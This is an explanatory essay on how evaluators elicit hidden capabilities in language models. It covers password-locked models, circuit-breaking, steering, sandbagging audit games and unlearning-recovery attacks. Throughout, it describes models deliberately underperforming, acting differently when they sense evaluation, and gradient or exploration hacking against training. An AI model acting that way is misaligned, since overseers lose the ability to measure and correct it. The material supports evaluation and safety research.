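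The opposite problem arises when a good golfer misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, but she can still make putts like that. To handle such cases, the philosopher Romy Jaster says that a person has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. "Sufficiently high" is a pass mark, like δ, and "relevant" limits the conditions that count, which is part of what b does. Other philosophers treat abilities as dispositions to succeed when trying, as fragility is a disposition to break. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) argues that this approach has some of the same problems as the conditional analysis.

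The definition can leave out the budget, but evaluators need one to apply it. Under Harding and Sharadin's method, evaluators test several sets of conditions and conclude that the model lacks the ability if none works. They still have to decide how many sets to test.

### Having an ability and being able to acquire it

Any version of the fact view has to distinguish a model that has an ability from one that could acquire it. Aristotle made this distinction for people in *On the Soul*. Any human being is a potential knower of grammar, because human beings can learn it. Someone who has studied grammar is a potential knower in another sense, because she can use her knowledge whenever she likes unless something external prevents her. Someone who is now using it, say to recognise a letter A, knows in the fullest sense.

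Aristotle thought that learning grammar changes a person in a way that using it does not, just as building a house doesn't alter the builder. He wrote that what leads someone from having knowledge to using it "ought not to be called teaching but something else". He compared the potential to learn and the potential to use what one has learned to a boy's and an adult's potential to become a general.

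Prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged, is most like helping someone use what she already knows. A blank network that could learn chemistry is more like the boy. Tools complicate this comparison, because a model that multiplies with a calculator may be unable to multiply without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *narrow* abilities, which depend only on a person's internal constitution, from *wide* abilities, which also depend on her surroundings. Two identical copies of a model have the same narrow abilities, but a copy with a calculator has a wide ability that a copy without one lacks. If much of the rise from 4% to 30% came from tools like this, the rise is stronger evidence of what the whole system can do than of what the model can do by itself.

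Aristotle distinguished acquiring an ability from exercising one already acquired, and fine-tuning may involve either or both. Someone who played the piano as a child but hasn't touched one for thirty years may be unable to play a piece today, yet able to relearn it in a week. She falls between a trained musician who can play at will and a beginner who needs years of lessons. A model whose score rises from 30% to 61% after fine-tuning on 50 examples could be in a similar position.

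A fine-tuning budget separates abilities that take little training to produce from those that take a lot. This roughly matches the line between having an ability and being able to acquire it, because people usually need less help to use a skill than to learn one. But a model can also learn something new within a small budget. For example, no existing model contains a random six-digit door code chosen this morning, though a single training example supplies it. The code takes only about 20 bits to specify, fewer than most one-sentence prompts, so it falls within almost any budget.

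### Measuring the whole curve

An evaluator who takes the relative view needs a unit of budget that covers prompts, examples and parameter changes. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured the budget in trained parameters, which leaves out prompts. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures all three in bits. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a language model learns almost everything it knows in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which kind of answer to give.

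They define a task T by its possible inputs, how often each one occurs, and a rule for scoring the answers. The *task complexity* at a required score δ is

C(T_δ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ

A program that solved 90% of grade-school maths problems would have to read English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. If the program could use a trained model, it could leave most of that to the model. Writing θ for the model's parameters,

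C(T_δ | θ) = length in bits of the shortest program that, with access to θ, scores at least δ

Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model *(b, δ)-adaptable* to the task when

C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b

If the shortest program that gets a model to 50% is 5,000 bits long, the model is adaptable at a budget of 10,000 bits but not at 1,000.

A small value of C(T_δ | θ) is not always to the model's credit. A program that multiplies whole numbers is short, and it can ignore the model entirely, so even a model with random parameters is adaptable to multiplication at a small budget. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore define the information that a model contains about a task as

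C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

which for multiplication is small whatever the model. For grade-school maths it is probably large, but they cannot measure it, because that would require finding the shortest program that solves the problems without any trained model.

### What a few thousand bits can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two versions of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion) on grade-school maths, English–French translation and following instructions. Each of their programs contained a prompt, a set of fine-tuning examples or an adapter. They used the model itself to compress the text, so words it already predicted well added few bits, as in the EDL calculation.

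Without adaptation, the pre-trained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. With a program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, Olmo3-32B solved 72.2%. Some of those bits were overhead, since the script for running a prompt took 3,704 bits without the prompt itself. On translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

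Olmo3-32B needed about 275 times as many bits to gain six more points on the maths problems and reach 78.4%. The total was about 1.2 million bits, roughly the size of one photograph. Even the longest programs did little better.

Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, fine-tuning examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. An evaluator who uses only one of these methods will underestimate the model over much of that range of lengths. Earlier researchers had trained only a model's output layer and concluded from the poor results that mathematical reasoning needs more than superficial knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared that method with others and found programs that were both shorter and more successful.

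The amount of training a model has already had makes a large difference. The best score obtained from Olmo3-7B on the maths problems was 1.1% with random parameters and 67.6% after pre-training. Reaching 67.6% took a program of about 5 million bits. After *post-training*, in which developers train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems, programs longer than about 10,000 bits added little to the score.

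Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as evidence that post-training makes what a model learned in pre-training much easier to reach. But they note that developers had included training data for the maths and instruction tasks in post-training, which could partly explain the result. Some of the 5 million bits may have become unnecessary because the model learned the task during post-training.

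Before post-training, SmolLM3 reached its best maths score only with a program of about 50 billion bits. The model's 3 billion parameters take up 48 billion bits at 16 bits each. A program that long could contain a complete replacement for the model, so success at that budget need not depend on anything in the original. This sets a rough upper limit on budgets in bits, because once the program is as large as the model, almost any model of that size may count as able to do the task.

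Below that limit, it is hard to say which budget is right. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask whether 1,000 bits and 90% accuracy would count as superficial adaptation, and find no principled way to choose a single pair of b and δ, so they publish the whole curve. An evaluator who takes the relative view therefore has reason to report results at several budgets, since the view doesn't single one out.

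### Why nobody can prove the minimum

The 4,358-bit program shows that Olmo3-32B needs *at most* 4,358 bits to reach 72.2%. To show that it needs that many, someone would have to rule out every shorter program. The number of shorter programs has more than 1,300 digits. Some of them would also run forever, and no general method can tell which ones.

A deeper obstacle is that task complexity is *uncomputable*, meaning that no program can calculate it for every task. The complexity of printing a given string, for example, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose a program could calculate this length for any string. Someone could then write a slightly longer program that goes through all strings, finds the first one whose shortest program has at least a million bits, and prints it. But this new program would be much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

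Limiting how long each program may run would remove this obstacle in principle, but there would still be far too many programs to try. Experiments therefore give only upper bounds on task complexity. A mathematical argument can occasionally give a lower bound. If someone generates a random 1,000-bit key after a model is trained, the chance that any program shorter than 980 bits can print it, with or without the model, is less than one in a million. There are too few programs that short to cover all the possible keys. Nobody has a comparable argument for a skill such as planning a cyberattack.

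So even the relative view does not make "cannot" provable. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example measures her budgets in bits, and her best tool-using program is 40,000 bits long while her best program with 50 training examples is 60,000. She has shown that the model is adaptable to the task at 60,000 bits with a pass mark of 50%. She can also report 30% as the best score she found at 40,000 bits, but she can't conclude that 40,000 bits are not enough, because a better program of the same length might have reached 50%.

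### What someone could reach

The actor view avoids some of these difficulties because the evaluator needs to estimate only what a particular person would find, not the best program that exists. Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can create malware from the claim that inexperienced programmers can create malware using it. The second may be true even if the first is false, since a programmer can fix the model's mistakes. An evaluator who takes the actor view should set her pass mark for what the person and the model achieve together, because a model that scores 30% alone might be enough for someone who can do the rest.

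On the relative view, the verdict on a model can change even when the model does not. If somebody puts 50 good demonstrations of the task online, a hobbyist with an open-weight model may go from 30% to 61% overnight. The model's curve is the same, but the hobbyist can now reach a point further along it. On the fact view, a verdict that was right yesterday is still right today, because the model has not changed.

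This suggests combining the two by publishing the curve and then estimating how far along it each actor could get. But a curve in bits is a poor guide for that estimate, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. For the maths problems, they drew on a collection of 395,000 training examples and tried many settings. Someone with less data might never find the same short program. A random 60-bit key is even shorter, yet finding it could take a quintillion guesses. Bits also leave out computing at run time, so a program that makes a thousand attempts may be hardly longer than one that makes a single attempt. To use such a curve, evaluators would need to add the time, money and expertise required to reach each point.

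Evaluators should also compare what each actor can do with the model to what he could do without it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest this comparison for open-weight releases, because publishing a model's weights does not make a dangerous task easier if the model contains little information about it. Evaluators cannot measure how much information the model contains directly, so they would have to test people with and without the model.

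This seems the most useful meaning of "can" for decisions about misuse. A company can plan safeguards around the finding that customers would probably stay below 50% and a thief with a specialist would probably exceed it, without settling whether the model had the ability all along.

The actor view is much less useful when the worry is sabotage by the model itself, because there is no outside attacker whose budget the evaluator can match. The evaluator then needs to know what the model could do with the prompts, tools and computing available to it in deployment, including anything it doesn't show in tests. The fact view is hard to avoid here, and a failed search for an ability is only as strong as the evidence that the search would have found the ability if the model had it.

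## How reliably does fine-tuning find abilities known to be there?

Researchers can test whether a search would find an ability by hiding one in a model. They then try to recover it using only methods available to an evaluator who doesn't know it is there. Because they know what score the model can reach, they can measure how much of that score each method recovers.

### Locking an ability behind a password

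Greenblatt and colleagues built *password-locked models* in 2024. They started with strong models of about 7 billion parameters and trained a copy of each to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, usually one with 1 billion parameters. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which they put before and after the problem. Most of the other prompts contained a wrong password, so the copy had to learn that particular sentence.

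In ordinary testing, the password-locked model performs poorly because it doesn't show an ability it has. The researchers use its score with the password as a ceiling, then fine-tune the model without the password and measure how close its score gets to that ceiling.

Greenblatt and colleagues used five tasks. One was a toy task in which small models applied a series of simple functions to digits. The table shows the results for the other four when models were fine-tuned on good demonstrations.

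| Task | Number of problems | Result with good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Close to the ceiling, often mostly recovered with one demonstration |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Close to the ceiling, often mostly recovered with one demonstration |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | Levels off after a few demonstrations, well below the ceiling |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Close to the ceiling, but only after a few hundred demonstrations |

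On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations worked little better than fine-tuning on four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions need more demonstrations because each answer is less informative and easier to memorise.

A correct demonstration can still be a poor one for training, as happened with critiques, the researchers' term for explanations of faulty programs. The locked model was trained on critiques written by GPT-4, which it probably couldn't imitate well. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead trained it on critiques from their own strong model, it came very close to the ceiling. An evaluator testing a real model could not do this, because she would need the model's best answers before finding a way to get them.

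Fine-tuning also recovered less of the models' ability when the demonstrations were often wrong. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their ceilings, and extra demonstrations didn't close the gap. This problem matters most when a model may be better at a task than anyone who could demonstrate it. Greenblatt and colleagues think it weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier version of Claude.

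The demonstrations did not have to cover every subject. Training on one kind of maths problem unlocked the others, and training on one group of multiple-choice subjects usually helped with the rest, though by varying amounts. Training often carried over in this way even when each subject had its own password.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers. They repeated this 50 times, using 32,000 answers in all. On programs and critiques, methods like this recovered most of the hidden performance if the weak model that the locked one imitated was good enough. The methods did worse on maths when the weak model was very bad at it, because the locked model produced too few correct solutions to learn from. Training first on a few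 mediocre demonstrations often helped.

Some results suggest that the locks were shallow. On two of the four main tasks, training a locked model on the *weak* model's answers slightly raised its accuracy, although those answers contained no sign of the better ones. On the toy task, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding of thin wrappers around old abilities.

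### Stronger locks and other ways in

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the ability harder to recover by adding *circuit-breaking*, which trains a model so that its internal activity is diverted whenever it would otherwise use the hidden ability. They then compared prompting, fine-tuning and *activation steering*, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs.

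On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both ordinary password-locked models and circuit-broken ones, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues also found signs that combining methods helps, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the necessary access.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) soon overturned the verdict on steering by changing the method in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. The earlier method added some amount to the model's activity in a chosen direction. Theirs sets the activity in that direction to its level when the model answers honestly. In one model they examined closely, accuracy stayed low until the activity passed a threshold and then rose sharply, which would explain why a smaller increase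 did nothing.

On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the new method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. For example, if a model scored 25% when locked and 85% with the password, recovering 94% of the gap would raise its locked score to about 81%. On three models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, Le and colleagues recovered 99% and 94% of the gap for two Mistral models and 44% for a Gemma model. The method failed on circuit-broken models. On programming, it worked better for models that specialise in code than for a general one.

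To use this method, an evaluator has to know what the model's activity looks like when it is performing at its full ability. Le and colleagues could find out by giving the model its password. If a model had learned on its own to underperform, the evaluator would have no password and would need some other situation in which she knew the model was performing at its full ability.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, giving four models the same 400 questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They looked at how the activity of the models' attention heads (components that pass information between words) varied together, then switched off the heads whose connections had weakened most. This recovered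 more of the suppressed performance than switching off random heads, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were told to answer correctly.

Fine-tuning doesn't require an honest version of the model for comparison, which is a large advantage when an evaluator doesn't know whether the model is hiding anything. But for the most advanced tasks, the evaluator may have neither demonstrations nor a way to score answers.

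### Searching without knowing what is hidden

In these experiments, the researchers knew that the model had a hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could identify sandbagging models without being told which they were. The team, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, split into two groups. A red team made five models, some of which were sandbagging, and a blue team had to work out which ones.

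Two of the five models were sandbagging. Cedar imitated a weaker model on many kinds of task, and Oak did so only on hacking challenges. The red team gave two of the other three models strange habits, such as overusing double negatives, to draw suspicion. The third, Yew, was a small, weak model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger.

At first, the blue team could not train the models. In 160 person-hours, it read transcripts, tried many prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, suspected all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Prompting misled the team because apparently irrelevant prompts sometimes raised the honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'.

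The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. It trained on a single transcript of a Claude model solving a problem from the test. Cedar's scores rose so much that the team correctly identified it as a sandbagger. But the team didn't have time to set up this training for the hacking challenges, so it missed Oak. When the researchers tried it after the game, one demonstration raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points. Writing one demonstration takes little work, but an evaluator also has to do the engineering needed to train on it.

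Taylor and colleagues made four sandbagging models, including two from a practice game, and one demonstration from the right task was enough to restore the full hidden performance of each. This is weak evidence about how often the method would fail, because a method that worked on only half of such models would still succeed with all four about one time in 16.

Fine-tuning was much less reliable for measuring how much ability a model was hiding. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, less than fine-tuning did, so fine-tuning brought out or taught something beyond what the lock had hidden. Fine-tuning also raised one honest model's score on hard science questions by 10 points. In noughts and crosses, most models approached a perfect score after training on one game, because their opponent always responded in the same way and they could win by repeating the moves from that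 game.

The team also picked the point in training where the model scored best on the test, which would tend to raise scores even for a model that wasn't sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to avoid underestimating a model can accept some overestimation. But if she wants to know whether the model was sandbagging, she needs to compare its gain with the gain that the same training produces in models known not to sandbag.

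Taylor and colleagues found less transfer between tasks than the 2024 results might suggest. Training Cedar on a science question also improved its hacking and its noughts and crosses, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking. They also trained the models to comply with harmful requests, which had unlocked models in earlier studies, including Hofstätter and colleagues'. This did not raise the sandbaggers' scores and lowered most of them.

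### What cheap fine-tuning depends on

According to Redwood Research, fine-tuning removes a model's underperformance only if several conditions hold. A model that would underperform on the test must also be likely to underperform on the training tasks. Training must then penalise that underperformance, either because the demonstrations are better than the model's answers or because good answers score higher than bad ones. Finally, the penalty must change the model's behaviour, and the change must carry over to the test.

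Oak shows what happens when training tasks differ from the test in the way that matters. Redwood Research gives a similar example in which an evaluator randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, such as colluding with other AI systems, there is an even chance that this task ends up in the test set and training never penalises the underperformance. More examples of the five training tasks would not solve the problem.

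Selective sandbagging can look odd, since a model that does badly at one task but well at similar ones may attract attention. A model that underperforms on everything is likely to have that behaviour trained away. But Redwood Research points out that evaluators can only notice an odd result if they have some idea of what to expect. They may have no such idea for a new kind of task, such as a model manipulating its internal activity to fool a monitoring tool.

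Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that fine-tuning can get around deliberate hiding in some circumstances. A sandbagging model can answer any prompt badly, but training penalises the bad answer and changes the parameters that produced it. According to Redwood Research, the main reason he gave that supervised fine-tuning might still fail was *gradient hacking*, in which a model strategically interferes with its own training. Redwood Research thinks gradient hacking would probably require very advanced abilities. If it were the only danger, evaluators could put a lot of trust in fine-tuning current models.

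Redwood Research is more worried about failures that require no scheming by the model, such as using too few demonstrations or training a model to imitate people when its own strategy works better. For example, in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents check their scores about eight times as often as human experts do. An agent trained to check as rarely as people do might perform worse.

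Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments support this view. Their models did not interfere with training, yet fine-tuning fell short on critiques because of the form of the demonstrations, and on other tasks because of Llama 7B's mistakes. Fine-tuning can also damage an ability. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary model, with no concealed abilities, on a weaker model's answers to everyday requests. The share of harder software flaws it found fell from 71% to 32%. Evaluators who train a model on poor data could make it less capable and then report the lower score as its limit, so they should also keep the best score from before training.

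Deliberate resistance is still worth planning for, because it affects how much a larger budget helps. An evaluator with too few demonstrations can pay for more. But a model could avoid good answers so consistently during reinforcement learning that there would be nothing to reward, which is called *exploration hacking*. If it gave a good answer once in a million attempts, the 32,000 answers in Greenblatt and colleagues' procedure would have only about a 3% chance of including one, and ten times as many would have only about a 27% chance.

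Redwood Research, drawing on Hubinger, suggests that people could often deal with this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does so. They could also start with demonstrations, if they have any. Both remedies require someone to know roughly what a good attempt looks like. If a model could tell that it hadn't written the demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning, it might imitate them during training and go back to underperforming when it writes its own answers in the test.

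Taylor and colleagues treat exploration hacking as a possibility but did not test for it. Finke and colleagues studied resistance to further training more generally. They found that training easily unlocked ordinary password-locked models, while models built to resist it took longer but were eventually unlocked too. An evaluator who suspects deliberate resistance therefore can't assume one demonstration is a sufficient budget just because it was enough for Cedar and Oak.

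### Are planted abilities like natural ones?

In all these experiments, researchers either trained the model to underperform or told it to. Niyigaba and colleagues call this developer-induced sandbagging and distinguish it from model-initiated sandbagging, which arises from goals the model has learned. They cite earlier research in which models underperformed in controlled settings without explicit instructions. Such a model might decide how to act by reasoning about its situation, while a password-locked model can follow a fixed rule.

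It isn't obvious which kind would be harder to unlock. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with goals of its own might adapt to attempts at elicitation. But such a model might also be easier to catch, because it might have to work out when to underperform in reasoning that evaluators can read. Redwood Research argues that the cause of underperformance may not matter much, because removing the habit of sandbagging is a simple change, like removing refusals, which takes very few examples. If fine-tuning worked on models that underperformed for several quite different reasons, that would be good evidence for this argument.

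Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model, without a password, to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested that it was being evaluated. Their steering method recovered 99% of the performance gap. However, an internal direction that unlocked one kind of sandbagging (prompted, fine-tuned or reinforcement-trained) did not work on another. Fine-tuning may carry over better, because it does not depend on finding the right direction.

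Many natural elicitation failures involve no sandbagging. A model may never have learned to use what it knows for a particular task, and planted abilities may be a poor guide to such cases. For most of their tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong model to do the task well before locking it. They acknowledge that this may have made the good answers unusually easy for fine-tuning to bring back, and they consider their results less informative about unintentional failures than about intentional sandbagging.

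In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' tests, after post-training that included similar maths problems, Olmo3-7B needed hundreds of times less adaptation to reach its best maths performance than it had before. A password-locked model has already had its equivalent of that post-training, so an evaluator who bases her fine-tuning budget on how quickly she can unlock one may stop far too early when testing for an ability that nobody has trained the model to use.

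Researchers also can't plant an ability they don't know how to elicit. They need the score with the password to know how much there is to find, so their tests cover only abilities that somebody has already elicited and leave out the ones evaluators are most likely to miss. Some researchers have proposed using censored language models instead. Finke and colleagues explain that the knowledge these models withhold is real rather than implanted. Somebody still has to know the censored facts to check the answers, which is easier for historical events than for a new way to attack a computer network.

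Planted abilities are still useful for checking a particular evaluation. Before reporting that a model cannot do a task, an evaluator could lock a related ability behind a password in a copy of the model and give the copy, without the password, to the colleagues who do the elicitation. If they cannot recover the ability with the time, demonstrations and compute they have, their failure on the original model is only weak evidence that it cannot do the task. If they succeed, the evaluator has reason to think they would have recovered an ability locked in a similar way in the original, though they might still miss one that takes thousands of demonstrations to bring out.

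## What does a failed attempt show about a better-resourced one?

When evaluators fail to get a model to do a dangerous task, the developer would like to conclude that attackers will fail too. The argument has three steps:

1. The evaluators spent a budget b, and their best score, S(b), was below the required score δ.
2. The threat actor has a budget B, which is no larger than b.
3. Therefore the threat actor will also score below δ.

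The argument that an actor will fail because the evaluators did relies on several unstated assumptions, in addition to the fact that a larger budget never lowers the best score. The actor must get no more out of each dollar or training example than the evaluators did. The actor's budget B must be no larger than the evaluators' budget b in every resource that matters, including expert labour as well as computing. The test must resemble the real task closely enough that a score below the threshold δ means failure at the real one. Nothing relevant can change between the test and the attack.

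If the actor has more resources than the evaluators, step 2 is false and the conclusion no longer follows. In the invented example, the evaluator stopped at 30%, with a pass mark of 50%. Her result didn't apply to anyone who could write 50 demonstrations, and such a person would have reached 61%. To rule him out, she needed a reason to think that his extra resources would add less than 20 points. A single failed attempt can't provide that reason, because it shows the score at one budget but doesn't show how quickly the score rises with a larger one.

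### Standing in for people and standing in for the model

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* sets an upper limit on what people could achieve by modifying the model or building on it, so the evaluators stand in for attackers. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* sets an upper limit on what the model might do by itself if something in ordinary use triggered behaviour it hadn't shown in tests. This requires a stand-in that behaves at least as dangerously as the real model plausibly could. For example, a company worried that its coding model might plant security holes could have a team prompt the model to plant them, then count how many get past the company's checks.

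The argument from b to B is about people trying to elicit a capability from a model. A model acting by itself has no elicitation budget to compare with the evaluators' budget, so evaluators have to argue that their training or prompting would have brought out whatever the model could do in deployment.

Redwood Research thinks the argument is fairly simple for human-bounding elicitation, as long as the model and its surroundings stay fixed. The evaluators compare their own labour and skills with the attackers'. A team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists likely to try, and each contractor would probably be more skilled. A terrorist can read new research on fine-tuning, but the contractors can read it too and repeat their tests.

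Publishing the weights makes this comparison much harder. The developer's test ends at release, but other people may work on the model for years, using methods that didn't exist at the time. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". An attacker doesn't have to be as capable as that community, because he can download what it produces. He may spend only a few hundred dollars himself, but B also includes all the useful work that others have released for free. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore asks developers to consider the full range of variants that people might make from a published model, including by fine-tuning it, merging it with other models or editing its weights.

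### What OpenAI's test of gpt-oss covered

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker of gpt-oss would have a seven-figure computing budget, good reinforcement-learning software and the ability to collect specialist data. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match.

The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 and with three open-weight models that were already available: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had built training data specifically for that weakness. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

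Fine-tuning made less difference in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and a scaffold that made the model choose among several possible next steps each added at most four points.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This is the safer direction to err in, because it would make gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over them than it was.

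They also list ways they may have underestimated gpt-oss itself. Their training sets were fairly small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not try further pre-training on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. A better-resourced attacker could improve on all of these. In the model card, OpenAI describes such testing as aiming to cover "a reasonable range of ways" a malicious party could modify the model, which is a more modest aim than finding the worst case.

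METR (2025) reviewed the methods under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR was not asked to consider actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could download that version for free, and the finding about gpt-oss would not cover it.

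The result is evidence that a skilled team with a few million dollars of computing and the training methods of mid-2025 would probably not have made gpt-oss much more dangerous than o3. That was useful to know before the release, but it is weaker evidence about a team with ten times the money, or about a hobbyist in 2028.

### Sixteen steps and ten thousand

Researchers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models and then measured how much fine-tuning restores it. They report their fine-tuning budgets precisely, in training steps or tokens.

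In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods of *unlearning*, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, to the open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They targeted biology knowledge that could help with weapons as well as with medicine, and tested for it with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The most successful method, a form of circuit-breaking, cut accuracy from 70% to 26%. The best attack that altered the model's weights or internal activity brought it back to 66%.

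Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, yet the attacks recovered more than 30 percentage points from every unlearning method that left the model otherwise useful. With six of the eight methods, a single training step recovered more than 25 points. Only TAR, a method designed to withstand tampering, resisted the attacks, with just one of nine gaining more than 10 points. But TAR had badly damaged the model, which often struggled to write fluent text.

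In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text from which they had removed documents about biological threats, including about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They then fine-tuned the models on biology papers from the removed subject area. They report that the filtered models showed substantial resistance to this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by earlier methods could withstand.

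Those two figures are consistent. Each step used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or 32,768 tokens in all, so the full run of 305 million tokens would fill about 9,300 steps. The run went through the same documents twice, so about half of those tokens were repeats.

Withstanding 10,000 steps is a weaker defence than it may sound, because the run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and would cost less than $150 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour for each. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a very large number in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time. The biology papers came from a project whose datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and actually dangerous material could be harder still to collect.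 An attacker who already had the data would face a much smaller obstacle than one who had to create it.

### Missing, or expensive to restore?

The knowledge was probably still present in the models that recovered within 16 steps and absent from those that resisted fine-tuning for 10,000. The number of steps is only part of the reason to think so, because the content of the training text also matters. A hundred or so extracts from biology papers could hardly contain the answers to a broad set of exam questions, so the unlearned models must have kept most of the knowledge.

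O'Brien and colleagues ran a cleaner test by fine-tuning models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles unrelated to biological threats. Circuit-broken models quickly regained the suppressed knowledge. The articles couldn't have taught it to them, so the models must already have had it. The filtered models' scores did not change, as we would expect if they lacked the knowledge, although a better-hidden ability could produce the same result.

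Resistance to fine-tuning on *relevant* text is harder to interpret. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the pre-training text. For some models, they also interrupted pre-training every 50 steps to train the model to be worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much fine-tuning each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about a billion parameters, a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while one also trained to be worse at medical text needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many.

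Some of that difference could come from medical knowledge that the filter let through and the suppression removed. But Glarou and Jaggi also applied an unlearning method to a filtered model after pre-training. That model started out slightly worse at medical questions than the suppressed one, yet it caught up after only 0.15 million tokens. So a model's score before fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the ability. A model may resist fine-tuning because the knowledge is missing, because training has made the subject harder to learn or, as with TAR, because the model is too damaged to learn much.

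An ability can also be largely missing and still take little training to add. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Glarou and Jaggi applied the same kind of filtering to a billion-parameter model, which caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after training on 230,000 tokens of medical papers. The filtered model already knew English and a good deal of biology, so it had much less to learn than a model starting from nothing.

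These results seem hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. The studies differed in subject, filter and model size, but also in the score they required. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model could predict medical papers well, which it may do partly by learning how such papers are written, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's own experiment, the suppressed billion-parameter model reached the target for medical papers after 2.09 million tokens, but still trailed the filtered model on medical questions when fine-tuning ended at roughly 16 million. A claim that a model resists fine-tuning therefore needs to specify δ as well as b.

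The table restates these findings with their budgets.

| Test | Effort | Finding at that level of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with OpenAI's methods, assuming a seven-figure computing budget | gpt-oss scored below o3 on most internal tests |
| Che and colleagues | At most 16 steps and 128 examples | Unlearned models that were still useful regained more than 30 points |
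| O'Brien and colleagues | About 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | Filtered models still resisted |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | 0.10 million tokens | The model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one |
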